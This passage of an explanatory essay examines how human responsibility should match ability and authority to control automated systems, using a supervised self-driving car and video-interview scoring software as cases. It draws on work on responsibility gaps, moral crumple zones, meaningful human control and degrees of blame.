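# Matching human responsibility to human control in automated driving and AI-based hiring

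## The two cases and the kinds of responsibility

The proportionality principle is the view that a person's responsibility for what an automated system does should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control it. It matters because many systems now act largely on their own while a human operator uses or supervises them. When such a system injures someone or treats someone unfairly, the operator is often the person closest to the event but not the one with the most influence over it.

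*Meaningful human control* illustrates the problem with two scenarios. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a group based at Delft University of Technology, released it as a preprint in 2021, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the final version in 2023.

### The supervised car

In the driving case, a car keeps its lane and speed, and detects and responds to objects and people on the road. It can normally complete a trip without help, which the manufacturer's advertising emphasises. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and resume control whenever the car issues a takeover request, with a visual message and a loud sound. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. Its software uses machine learning to recognise objects and predict their behaviour, which means that developers fitted it to examples, gathered in extensive testing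 on public roads, instead of writing out its rules.

The usual terms for such cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels. The table condenses the association's chart from *SAE Update* (2022).

| Level | Name | What the automation does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
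|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or helps for a moment, as in automatic emergency braking | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions, such as a traffic jam | Drive when the system requests it |
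| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions, as a local driverless taxi does | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere in all conditions | Nothing while the system is on |

The car in the scenario mixes two levels of automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call it conditionally automated, the name for Level 3, where a person drives only on request. Yet their driver must supervise all the time, which is a duty at Levels 0 to 2. This difference affects blame, because a Level 3 driver who reads until the alarm sounds and then takes over has fulfilled the role, while the driver in the scenario has neglected the duty to supervise. The levels cannot be used alone to settle such questions, since SAE intends them to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and a level applies to whichever feature is running at the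 time, not to the car as a whole.

### The scored interview

In the other scenario, an employer has a vacancy and a long list of applicants. Extra staff used to do the first round of selection. Now each applicant records video answers to set questions, and software scores the recordings.

To build a scoring program of this kind, developers take video interviews with the employer's current staff and the same people's annual performance evaluations, and the program finds patterns that link the two. It then correlates a new applicant's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness, and scores the applicant's suitability. The software ranks the applicants by score and lists those who reach a pass mark set by the employer. The rest are rejected, although no person decided to reject any of them in particular. Moving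 the pass mark changes how many applicants get through but not their ranking, which depends on the program and therefore on the old evaluations, including any favouritism in them.

Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of how the system produces them. The employer likes the system because it is cheap. The employer also hopes to make its workforce more diverse, and considers the system less prone to discriminatory bias than human screeners.

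Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues chose these two cases because they differ in time pressure, embodiment (a car is a physical object among other people, while a scoring program is not) and the people involved. The driver may have seconds to act, while the recruiter has days. The harm from driving is bodily and easy to see. The harm from unfair screening is spread over many applicants, each of whom knows only his or her own result, so it may stay hidden until someone compares whole groups. More time would therefore help the driver a great deal but would do little for the recruiter without more information.

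### Four things "responsible" can mean

Calling the driver responsible for a crash can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* takes its distinctions between kinds of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and most of what follows builds on them.

Causal responsibility concerns only what brought about the harm, not whether anyone did wrong. When a car hits a cyclist, the driver who did not brake is one cause, and the software that failed to recognise the cyclist is another. When an applicant who scores 69 is rejected, the employer who set the pass mark at 70 is a cause of the rejection.

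Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. The driver must stay alert and take over on request, and the employer must set a defensible pass mark and decide who gets the job. People who neglect these duties still hold the role. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver.

Someone is morally blameworthy when other people may fairly resent or censure what they did. A driver who watches a film on the motorway and misses the takeover request can be blameworthy, and so can a recruiter who notices that the software fails nearly every applicant over fifty and sends out the rejections anyway. Hart does not list blameworthiness by name, but he does list a precondition for it, capacity responsibility, which is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about them, and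 act accordingly.

Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or undergo punishment. A court might order the driver to compensate an injured pedestrian, or the employer to compensate applicants whom the screening unlawfully disadvantaged. Liability typically requires fault. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, a person is at fault for a harm if their act caused it, they intentionally or negligently made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort the act made likely. Strict liability does not require fault, so a person or company can owe money without deserving blame. Criminal law, by contrast, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore warn against simply decreeing that some human must answer for a machine. Such a rule may be unfair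 and hard to enforce in court if the person lacked the relevant control.

These meanings also differ in when they apply. A car maker can write the duty to supervise into the owner's manual years before any crash. Whether a driver deserves blame depends on what happened in a few seconds on the road, so nobody can judge it in advance. People confuse the two because neglecting a duty is such a common ground for blame. But when a company assigns a duty that no one could carry out, the case for blame is weak even though the duty exists on paper. The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also pointed out that finding one person responsible does not clear the others.

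### Control and knowledge

Blame has two classic conditions. The person must have been able to influence what happened (the control condition) and must have known, or been able to know, what was going on (the knowledge condition). Matthias (2004) requires both in *The responsibility gap*, where agents are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose from a suitable set of alternatives. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add to the knowledge condition that the person must be aware of their own responsibility at the time of the decision.

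Either condition can fail in either case. A driver who hears the alarm half a second before impact may know everything relevant but have no time to act on it. If the car misreads a pedestrian and no alarm sounds (a silent failure), the driver has working brakes but no signal to use them. The recruiter has some control, since they can change the pass mark or ignore the list, but without an explanation of the scores they cannot tell which rejections to undo.

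### Nobody blamed, or the wrong person blamed

Matthias argued that the two conditions produce a workable division of responsibility between the makers and users of ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies how a device will behave and so transfers control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down the house while properly using a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. A user with less control bears less responsibility, and sometimes none. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is to blame, and society bears the loss.

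He then supposed that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the terrain it has already crossed. The technician gave no command that led to the hole. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correct, and that the vehicle steered into the hole because of data it gathered after landing. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame because nobody had enough control over it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

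The argument relies heavily on machines that keep learning while in use. The car and the scoring program need not keep learning, since their developers trained them beforehand, and a maker can test a finished system more thoroughly than one that keeps changing. Matthias's point about opacity still applies, however. A neural network, a common kind of machine-learning program, stores what it has learned as the strengths of many connections, not as readable rules. Its makers can feed it test cases and observe the output, but they cannot look up what information it contains or, more importantly, lacks.

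*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which a human operator with limited control bears the blame and the technology keeps its reputation as faultless. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. Yet the clogged pipe that started the trouble had been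 causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Elish readily grants that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they took the blame while the control room's designers, the managers and the regulators largely escaped attention.

She also distinguishes a moral crumple zone from mere scapegoating, because the structure of the system itself directs blame towards the operator. In aviation, regulators count an autopilot as functioning correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and twenty seconds later, the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on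 the pilots' confusion. The driver of the supervised car is in much the same position, because a car that has sounded its alarm has worked as specified.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians' only warning was that some patients reported pain. By the time the press took up the story, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly soon after highly publicised accidents. If she is right, drivers are at greater risk of unfair blame than recruiters, because a fatal crash makes the news the same day, while a skewed shortlist comes to light slowly, if at all.

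Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones are opposite outcomes, but they can arise from the same situation. According to Elish, operators absorb responsibility when gaps in accountability appear around them, so blaming someone does not prove there was no gap.

### Meaningful human control

The most developed proposal for avoiding both failures began in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons, meaning that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the term is meant to specify the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. The phrase itself did not specify which kind that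 is, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to do so with a philosophical account that would also cover civilian systems.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on affects the outcome but has too little information and too few options to really control it. They instead adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can make the process unresponsive to reasons, and brainwashing can make it no longer the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful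 human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Good results so far do not prove that it does, because the system must also behave differently when the relevant facts or reasons differ. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Interview software could fail in the same way if it rewarded a tone of voice that happens to be common among current staff. Its shortlists would look sensible until a capable applicant with a different voice applied.

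The reasons can come from someone other than the operator. An automated car, for example, should follow the rules of the road as public authorities define them, not as one driver interprets them. Engineers can also help a car meet the condition by changing its surroundings, for instance by adding separate lanes that keep it away from cyclists it cannot handle safely. A system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose, so meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct.

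The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. The name comes from how philosophers treat drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink while knowing that a drive lay ahead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's past to everyone who designs, deploys and uses a system.

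The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose, they write, that the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Together they have all the required understanding, but no one person has all of it, and this creates a responsibility gap. The supervised car and the scored interview both come close to this. The driver knows that supervision is part of the job, but has seen advertising that emphasizes how well the car drives itself. The employer knows that hiring is its own decision but trusts scores it cannot check, while the developers who could explain the program's weak points may regard the choice of whom to hire as outside their responsibility.

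## The rule linking ability, authority and responsibility

The supervised car and the scored interview can both leave people answerable for results they had little power to change. To prevent this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. They took this rule from a 2012 framework by the engineer Frank Flemisch and five co-authors, who were thinking mainly of cars in which the driver and the automation share the driving.

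### The double bind

Flemisch's team built on an older idea that covered only authority and responsibility. They credited it to Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002) and Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), but *Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, gives a fuller account. In a "responsibility-authority double bind", people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the steps they think necessary.

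One of the book's examples is a nuclear power plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and this plant's managers told staff to follow them word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and asking for a formal change took a long time. Workers were at fault if they departed from a procedure and something went wrong, but also if they followed a bad procedure and it caused a problem. They coped by quietly bending the rules, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

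The other example is closer to hiring software. Some early expert systems for diagnosing faults asked the operator for data and then worked out the answer themselves. The operator remained responsible for the diagnosis, although the program controlled the process. Calling the program's answer "advice" did not help much, because operators were still wrong if they rejected a correct answer or accepted an incorrect one. They were also wrong if they rightly distrusted the program but then failed to solve the problem themselves. A recruiter with a ranked list of applicants faces the same risks.

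Hindsight worsens the bind. Dekker explains that investigators who look back from an accident find moments when someone could have prevented it. Such a moment may not have looked like a choice to the person involved. Investigators can find many of these moments when the person had formal authority, because a driver could always have braked and a recruiter could always have opened a rejected application.

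### Four terms and an inequality

Flemisch's team added ability to the double bind and defined each term. Control means influencing a situation so that it develops or stays the way the controlling party prefers. It normally involves a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting. Drivers who look away from the road may still be steering, but they cannot see the effect, so the loop is open.

Ability means having the skill and the resources, such as time, tools and staff, to carry out the steps of this loop. An excellent driver with half a second left therefore has very little ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of an employer who sees the software's assessments only after the selection has finished. However experienced that employer is, the information comes too late to use.

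Authority is what someone is permitted to do, and designers usually settle it in advance. The engineers divide it into control authority, which is permission to exercise a certain share of control, and control change authority, which is permission to change how control is shared. A driver who steers uses control authority, and one who switches the automation off uses control change authority. A recruiter may have permission to choose among the shortlisted applicants but not to stop using the software.

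Responsibility here covers both a duty given in advance and any blame afterwards. Ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but a person who has both may still do nothing. A sense of responsibility can motivate them to act.

The relation between the terms is a chain:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The rule treats ability, authority and responsibility as portions of control. People should be responsible for no more control than they have permission to exercise, and they should have permission to exercise only as much as they can handle. The engineers argue that giving someone responsibility without enough authority and ability is unfair, and that giving them authority without ability is unwise.

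However, comparing the amounts of ability, authority and responsibility is not enough. Suppose a driver had authority only over steering and responsibility only for braking, and each made up 30% of the control. The numbers would satisfy the inequality, but the driver would still be in a double bind. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues avoid this problem by also stating the rule in terms of tasks: people should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and have authority only over tasks they are able to perform.

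### Drawing the rule

Flemisch's team put all four concepts into one diagram. It starts with a horizontal scale that shows how a driver and a car divide control, from fully manual, where the driver does everything, to fully automated, where the car does everything.

The engineers then add a long bar for each party, covering the divisions of control it can handle. Short bars mark the divisions the designers permit, which correspond to the car's driving modes. A solid outline marks the mode in use, and a dashed outline marks the other available modes. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means a party may shift the division in that direction, and a dashed arrow means it may only suggest the shift.

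Vertical lines show how much control each party actually exerts. A marker labelled C shows the intended division of control, as a dashboard icon might, and one labelled R shows the division of responsibility. The engineers acknowledge that responsibility is rarely a precise number in advance, although people often divide it into percentages afterwards, for example in lawsuits.

In one of their examples, the driving conditions are so difficult that the driver can supply at most 40% of the control and the car at most 80%. The driver must therefore supply at least 20% and the car at least 60%. To extend the example with invented numbers, suppose the car has a manual mode, in which the driver does everything, and an automated mode, in which the driver supplies 30% of the control and the car 70%. Only the automated mode works in these conditions. Suppose the driver then looks at a phone and supplies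 only 10%.

| Share of control | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| The most each can handle | 40% | 80% |
| What each may exercise in the automated mode | 30% | 70% |
| What each exercises while the driver looks at a phone | 10% | 70% |

The actual shares add up to 80%, so there is a control deficit of 20 percentage points. A deficit can also arise when the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. If the driver and the software both act as though they are in control, there is a surplus, and their actions may conflict. The engineers consider a deficit more dangerous, because a car under too little control may crash.

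In this example, the rule allows the driver to carry up to 30% of the responsibility, because the driver had both the permission and the ability to do that share of the driving. A manufacturer that held the driver responsible for everything would exceed the limit by 70 percentage points. Even if the manufacturer argued that the driver had authority over all of the driving, because they could have switched to manual at any time, the limit would rise only to 40%. Permission to take over cannot raise the limit above the driver's ability, and the driver could not have handled more than 40% of the driving in these conditions.

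### Who has the final say in an emergency

Flemisch's team knowingly broke their own rule in one case. In their example of an emergency too sudden for the driver to react to, the car gains the authority to switch itself to full automation and deal with the danger. The driver keeps the authority to take control back, even though the driver's ability has collapsed. The team accepted this inconsistency because the liability and regulatory law of the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

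Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, quote a similar requirement from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which every driver must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". Taken literally, an override alone doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives the driver the authority to control the vehicle but not the ability.

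Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argued in 1995 that the human should not always have the final say. His probabilistic analysis accounted for operators who distrust a computer's warning or misread the situation, and for how events develop over time. He concluded that the division of responsibility between human and computer should change with the situation, especially where safety is at stake.

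A later example from aviation illustrates the argument. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) considers an aircraft that is speeding up for take-off when an alarm reports an engine failure. The pilot should abort the take-off below a speed called V1, but continue at or above it, because trying to stop could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. The alarm may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate.

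Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alarm, counting needless aborts, mistaken take-offs and runway overruns. He compared three decision-makers: the automation, a pilot who trusts the alarm when in doubt, and a pilot who distrusts it when in doubt. If the alarm sounds well below V1, the expected losses rank as follows:

distrustful pilot ≤ trusting pilot ≤ automation

The pilot should therefore decide, even allowing for human delay and error. If the alarm sounds so close to V1 that neither the pilot nor the automation can begin stopping in time, the order changes:

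automation ≤ distrustful pilot ≤ trusting pilot

In that case the automation should decide. Between these extremes, the best choice depends on the details.

Better information can change the result. Inagaki found that if the cockpit displayed a direct message, such as "Go" or "Abort", the three expected losses would be equal in the case closest to V1, so the pilot could keep the final say without adding to the expected loss. He and two co-authors tested this in a flight simulator. The messages helped people decide correctly, but some take-offs still ended in an overrun when the human had full authority, while none did when the computer could take over.

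Car drivers have less training than pilots and often less time to respond. A warning of a possible mid-air collision comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, whereas a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. Inagaki also reports computer simulations in which the vehicle ahead brakes sharply. There were significantly more accidents when the car only warned the driver than when it could also brake by itself, either at the same time as the warning or after the driver failed to respond. The simulated drivers' attention faded according to a model, so the size of the benefit for real drivers is uncertain.

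Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, likewise hold that whether humans should have final authority depends on the context. Their position fits the second link of the chain, that authority should not exceed ability, but it does not settle who deserves blame. When Inagaki calls a human or a computer "responsible" for a function, he usually means only that the human or computer has the job of performing it. But if a car takes over braking because the driver cannot react in time, the first link of the chain implies that the driver's responsibility for braking should fall too.

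### The rule as a condition of meaningful human control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have, and the rule is the third. The other three are that the system has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it may operate, that the people and machines involved have compatible representations of the system and its surroundings, and that the system's actions are explicitly linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

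The third property is meant to let people act on their responsibility while the system is running, so that they are more than scapegoats when it fails. Both humans and machines can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as exclusively human. So if a car takes over more of the driving, the responsibility the driver loses must go to other people, such as the car's engineers or the manufacturer's managers. The diagram by Flemisch's team is consistent with this, because the share of responsibility on the car's side belongs to the people and organisations behind the car.

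Giving a human the final say is not enough to satisfy the property, because the human may barely be able to use that authority. A driver with full authority over an automated car may have lost track of the traffic, or lost driving skill through lack of practice. A manager with the final say over whom to hire may merely sign off on the software's recommendations.

In their practical advice, Flemisch's team write that "authority should not be smaller than ability", which reverses the part of the rule that says authority should not be *larger* than ability. This is probably a slip, since they state the rule correctly elsewhere in the same work and the sentence introduces advice on checking whether people and machines have enough ability for their authority. If both versions held, authority and ability would have to be equal, and anyone capable of choosing staff would have to be allowed to do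 so. The team also mention a tendency for authority to be at least as great as ability, but they connect it mainly with people who rate their own abilities highly and want authority to match.

### A ceiling or a proportion

On the weaker, ceiling reading, the principle sets only upper limits: responsibility must not exceed authority, and authority must not exceed ability. On the stronger, proportional reading, responsibility should also rise as control rises.

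Both the inequality and the version about tasks support the ceiling reading. Flemisch and colleagues rely on the same idea when they give the moral crumple zone as an example of a case that breaks the rule, because people there are accountable without enough ability to control the machine. The ceiling reading protects operators well, but it does not ensure that anyone answers for the harm, because a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, breaks none of the limits.

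The same works support the proportional reading. Flemisch's team hold, as part of consistency, that whoever had more control, or that party's representatives, should carry more responsibility. Their example is someone who could have helped a person in danger, did nothing, and is blamed afterwards. But they say only that ability and authority *sometimes* create responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that "more responsibility is carried by the agents that exert more control", and call for responsibility to be "commensurate" with ability and authority.

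The sentence about "more control" does not follow from the limits, although it is presented as an implication of them. Suppose a manufacturer has the ability and authority to exercise 70% of the control and carries 10% of the responsibility, while a driver has the ability and authority to exercise 30% and carries 25%. Both are within their limits, yet the driver has less control and more responsibility than the manufacturer. The proportional reading therefore needs a separate argument.

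It also fits poorly with one of the comparisons that inspired the 2012 framework. A rider can control a horse directly with a tight rein or leave more to the horse with a loose one. According to Flemisch's team, the rider keeps most of the responsibility even with a loose rein, and the breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range. A rider who loosens the rein has less direct control but may be just as responsible, because the rider chose to loosen it.

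By looking away, the driver with the phone reduced their actual share of the control from 30% to 10%. If responsibility depended only on the control a person exerted, drivers could reduce their responsibility by neglecting their job. It is more plausible to base responsibility on the control that a person had the ability and authority to exert, whether or not they used it.

### Two ways to repair a mismatch

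If people have more responsibility than the rule allows, either reducing their responsibility or increasing their ability or authority can correct the mismatch. These two fixes affect who does what differently, and how well each one suits the situation differs between automated driving and AI-based hiring.

For the supervised car, the driver's responsibility could be lowered by making the manufacturer responsible for crashes that happen while the automation is on and has not asked the driver to take over. The driver would still have to respond to takeover requests, but would no longer have to catch every failure that the car doesn't signal. The driver's duties would then be close to those at Level 3. If the manufacturer did not accept the responsibility that the driver gives up, no one would hold it, and a responsibility gap would replace the moral crumple zone.

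The driver may already brake, steer or take over at any time, so raising the driver's authority would achieve little. The driver has too little ability, and the test cars in HAVEit, a European research project that the 2012 framework drew on, offer one way to raise it. Unlike the car in the scenario, those cars could detect drowsiness and distraction. They handed over control only when there were clear signs that the driver had taken it, such as pressure on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond to increasingly urgent alarms, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

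Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also suggest shared control, in which the driver and the car both act continuously instead of taking turns. They warn, however, that people adapt to assistance in unhelpful ways. For example, drivers may speed when a car helps them steer, and so lose some of the time the assistance was supposed to give them. If an emergency leaves too little time for any driver to react, training will not help. The remaining options are to lower the driver's responsibility or to give the car authority over the response, as Inagaki recommends.

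In hiring, lowering recruiters' responsibility could mean that they answer only for their choices among the shortlisted applicants, while the developers and the managers who bought the software answer for the ranking, and whoever set the pass mark answers for that. Raising recruiters' ability is more practical than raising drivers' ability, because recruiters have days to act. The employer could obtain explanations of the scores, train recruiters to interpret them, and have recruiters watch a sample of the rejected interviews before the rejections go out.

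Recruiters may also need more authority. Company rules could let them restore an applicant the software rejected, or suspend the software if its results look wrong. Recruiters who can spot a bad score but aren't allowed to change it are in the same double bind as the workers at the nuclear plant. But if they are allowed to change any score and can't tell which ones are wrong, they will probably end up approving the list. An employer that adds "review all rankings" to the job description without providing time or information increases recruiters' responsibility and makes the mismatch worse.

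## Does less control mean less blame?

The usual moral argument for the proportional reading, on which blame rises with control, starts from fairness:

1. Blaming people for a harm is fair only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. Opportunity comes in degrees, because people can have more or less time, information, skill and permission to act.
3. Blame should therefore come in degrees too, and people who had less opportunity deserve less of it.

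Step 3 does not follow from the other two. Age comes in degrees, but in the many countries where the voting age is 18, a 60-year-old's vote counts no more than a 20-year-old's. A fair opportunity could likewise be a minimum that people either reach or miss. Drivers with almost no control would then escape blame, but everyone above the minimum could be equally to blame. The argument also needs the premise that failing to avoid a harm is worse when the opportunity to avoid it was better.

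### Fair opportunity

The idea that blame requires a fair opportunity comes in large part from legal philosophy. In a 1961 essay on negligence, Hart wrote that the law should punish only people who had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" to obey it, and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, develop this into a theory of moral blame and criminal punishment.

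Brink and Nelkin work out what responsibility requires by looking at what excuses people. Some excuses concern the person, such as insanity, and others concern the situation, such as when a robber threatens to hurt someone's child unless the parent drives the getaway car. They conclude that responsible people need normative competence, the ability to recognise wrongdoing and to act on that recognition. Responsible people also need situational control, meaning that nothing outside them takes away a fair chance to use that ability.

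Drivers and recruiters usually have normative competence, so disputes over whether to blame them are mostly about their situation. Brink and Nelkin give one example of an external obstacle as lighting too poor for a person to see that someone else needs help. A driver whose automated system fails without warning is in a similar position, as is a recruiter given a list of unexplained scores.

Brink and Nelkin base responsibility on having these capacities, whether or not the person uses them. Otherwise nobody could blame weak-willed people, who by definition fail to do what they know they should, or the driver who looks at a phone.

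They also consider whether competence and situation each have a separate threshold or sometimes affect each other. The second option suits driving better. Four seconds may be a fair opportunity for an experienced driver who knows the car's weaknesses, but not for somebody who rented the car that morning.

### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza explain what kind of control responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their theory for automated systems. Fischer and Ravizza's explanation begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Jones is considering an action. Black wants him to do it and can interfere with his thinking to make sure he does. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible even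 though he could not have done otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires guidance control, not alternatives. A person has guidance control when the process behind the action is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. To be moderately responsive, the person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and be able to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate the pattern with a football fan who treats a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket. If he did not also treat a price of $2,000 as a reason, he would not understand why the price mattered.

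Frankfurt's case challenges the premise that blame requires an opportunity to avoid the harm. Suppose a driver deliberately steers at a cyclist, and a hidden software fault would have steered the car the same way if the driver had not. The cyclist would have been hit anyway, but the driver is plainly to blame.

The premise is most plausible for omissions, and most complaints about operators concern omissions, such as not braking or not opening a file. Fischer and Ravizza describe John, who sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save the child, and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him. John deserves blame for not trying, but he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child. A driver who ignores an alarm one second before impact is like John if even a perfect response would have come too late.

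### Graded and threshold accounts

Coates and Swenson think that control above the minimum needed for responsibility adds to blame. They compare two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Marcia has depression and had trouble getting off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Both are responsible, since both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, but Thomas seems more to blame.

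Coates and Swenson explain the difference by asking how much would have to change before the same way of thinking led each friend to act on a good reason. A duller film might have been enough for Thomas, but it would have taken something drastic, such as the fire, for Marcia. A person is less responsible when the necessary change is bigger.

People can also differ in how well they recognise reasons. A 14-year-old and a 37-year-old who each rob a shop might both have stopped if they had noticed a security camera. According to Coates and Swenson, the teenager is still less responsible because teenagers have a weaker grasp of moral reasons.

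Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that blame can also depend on how difficult the right action is and how much the person would have to sacrifice. She thinks that even a fine-grained measure of how responsive someone is to reasons does not fully capture these factors. A recruiter might know that the software has wrongly rejected someone, yet be likely to lose her job if she says so. Even if she fully understands the reasons to speak up and needs only a little encouragement to act on them, the risk to her job seems to reduce her blame for staying silent.

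On a threshold view, by contrast, anyone above the minimum level of control is fully responsible. Coates and Swenson report that Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility this way but allow blameworthiness to vary. A threshold view can therefore still distinguish malice from carelessness. In its strict form, however, control above the minimum does not increase blame.

The height of the threshold matters a great deal. Brink and Nelkin reject as too weak Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario. Someone with a paralysing fear of public places might leave home only under threat of imminent death. That person meets the requirement but seems to deserve an excuse for missing an appointment. Likewise, a driver is not fully responsible for missing a silent failure just because they would have caught it in some very unusual circumstances.

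To compare the two approaches, suppose three drivers are supervising the same model of car. Each car requests a takeover because a lorry has stopped ahead. The first driver gets one second's warning, the second gets four and the third gets ten. All three react slowly and crash. Suppose also that nobody can look up, understand the danger and brake in under two seconds, but most attentive drivers can do it in four and nearly everyone can in ten. These numbers are invented.

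| Warning | Blame for the crash if the threshold is three seconds | Blame for the crash on a graded view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | None | None |
| 4 seconds | Full | Partial |
| 10 seconds | Full | Full, or nearly |

The approaches disagree only about the driver with four seconds. If the threshold moved from three seconds to five, that driver would go from full blame to none, which is hard to justify when the driver's situation has not changed. Courts and employers may still prefer a threshold because it is easier to apply. That is a reason to use one in a rulebook, but it does not show that the drivers with four and ten seconds deserve the same blame.

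The graded view also has a problem if "proportional" means that blame rises in a straight line with control. A driver who ignores an alarm for sixty seconds is not six times as blameworthy as one who ignores it for ten, because ten seconds was already plenty of time to respond. More plausibly, blame starts at some minimum level of control, rises as control increases, and levels off once the person has ample opportunity to act.

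Blame also depends on things other than control. If the driver with ten seconds had braked at once and the brakes had failed, the driver would deserve no blame. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's theory of fair opportunity cannot explain why not knowing that an act is wrong matters morally. Two recruiters might have the same time, training and permissions, but one knows that the software is treating older applicants unfairly, while the other could have found out but hasn't. They had similar opportunities to intervene, but the one who knew seems more to blame. The proportional reading can allow for this if we use it to compare only people who are alike in other respects.

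### Does blame add up to 100 per cent?

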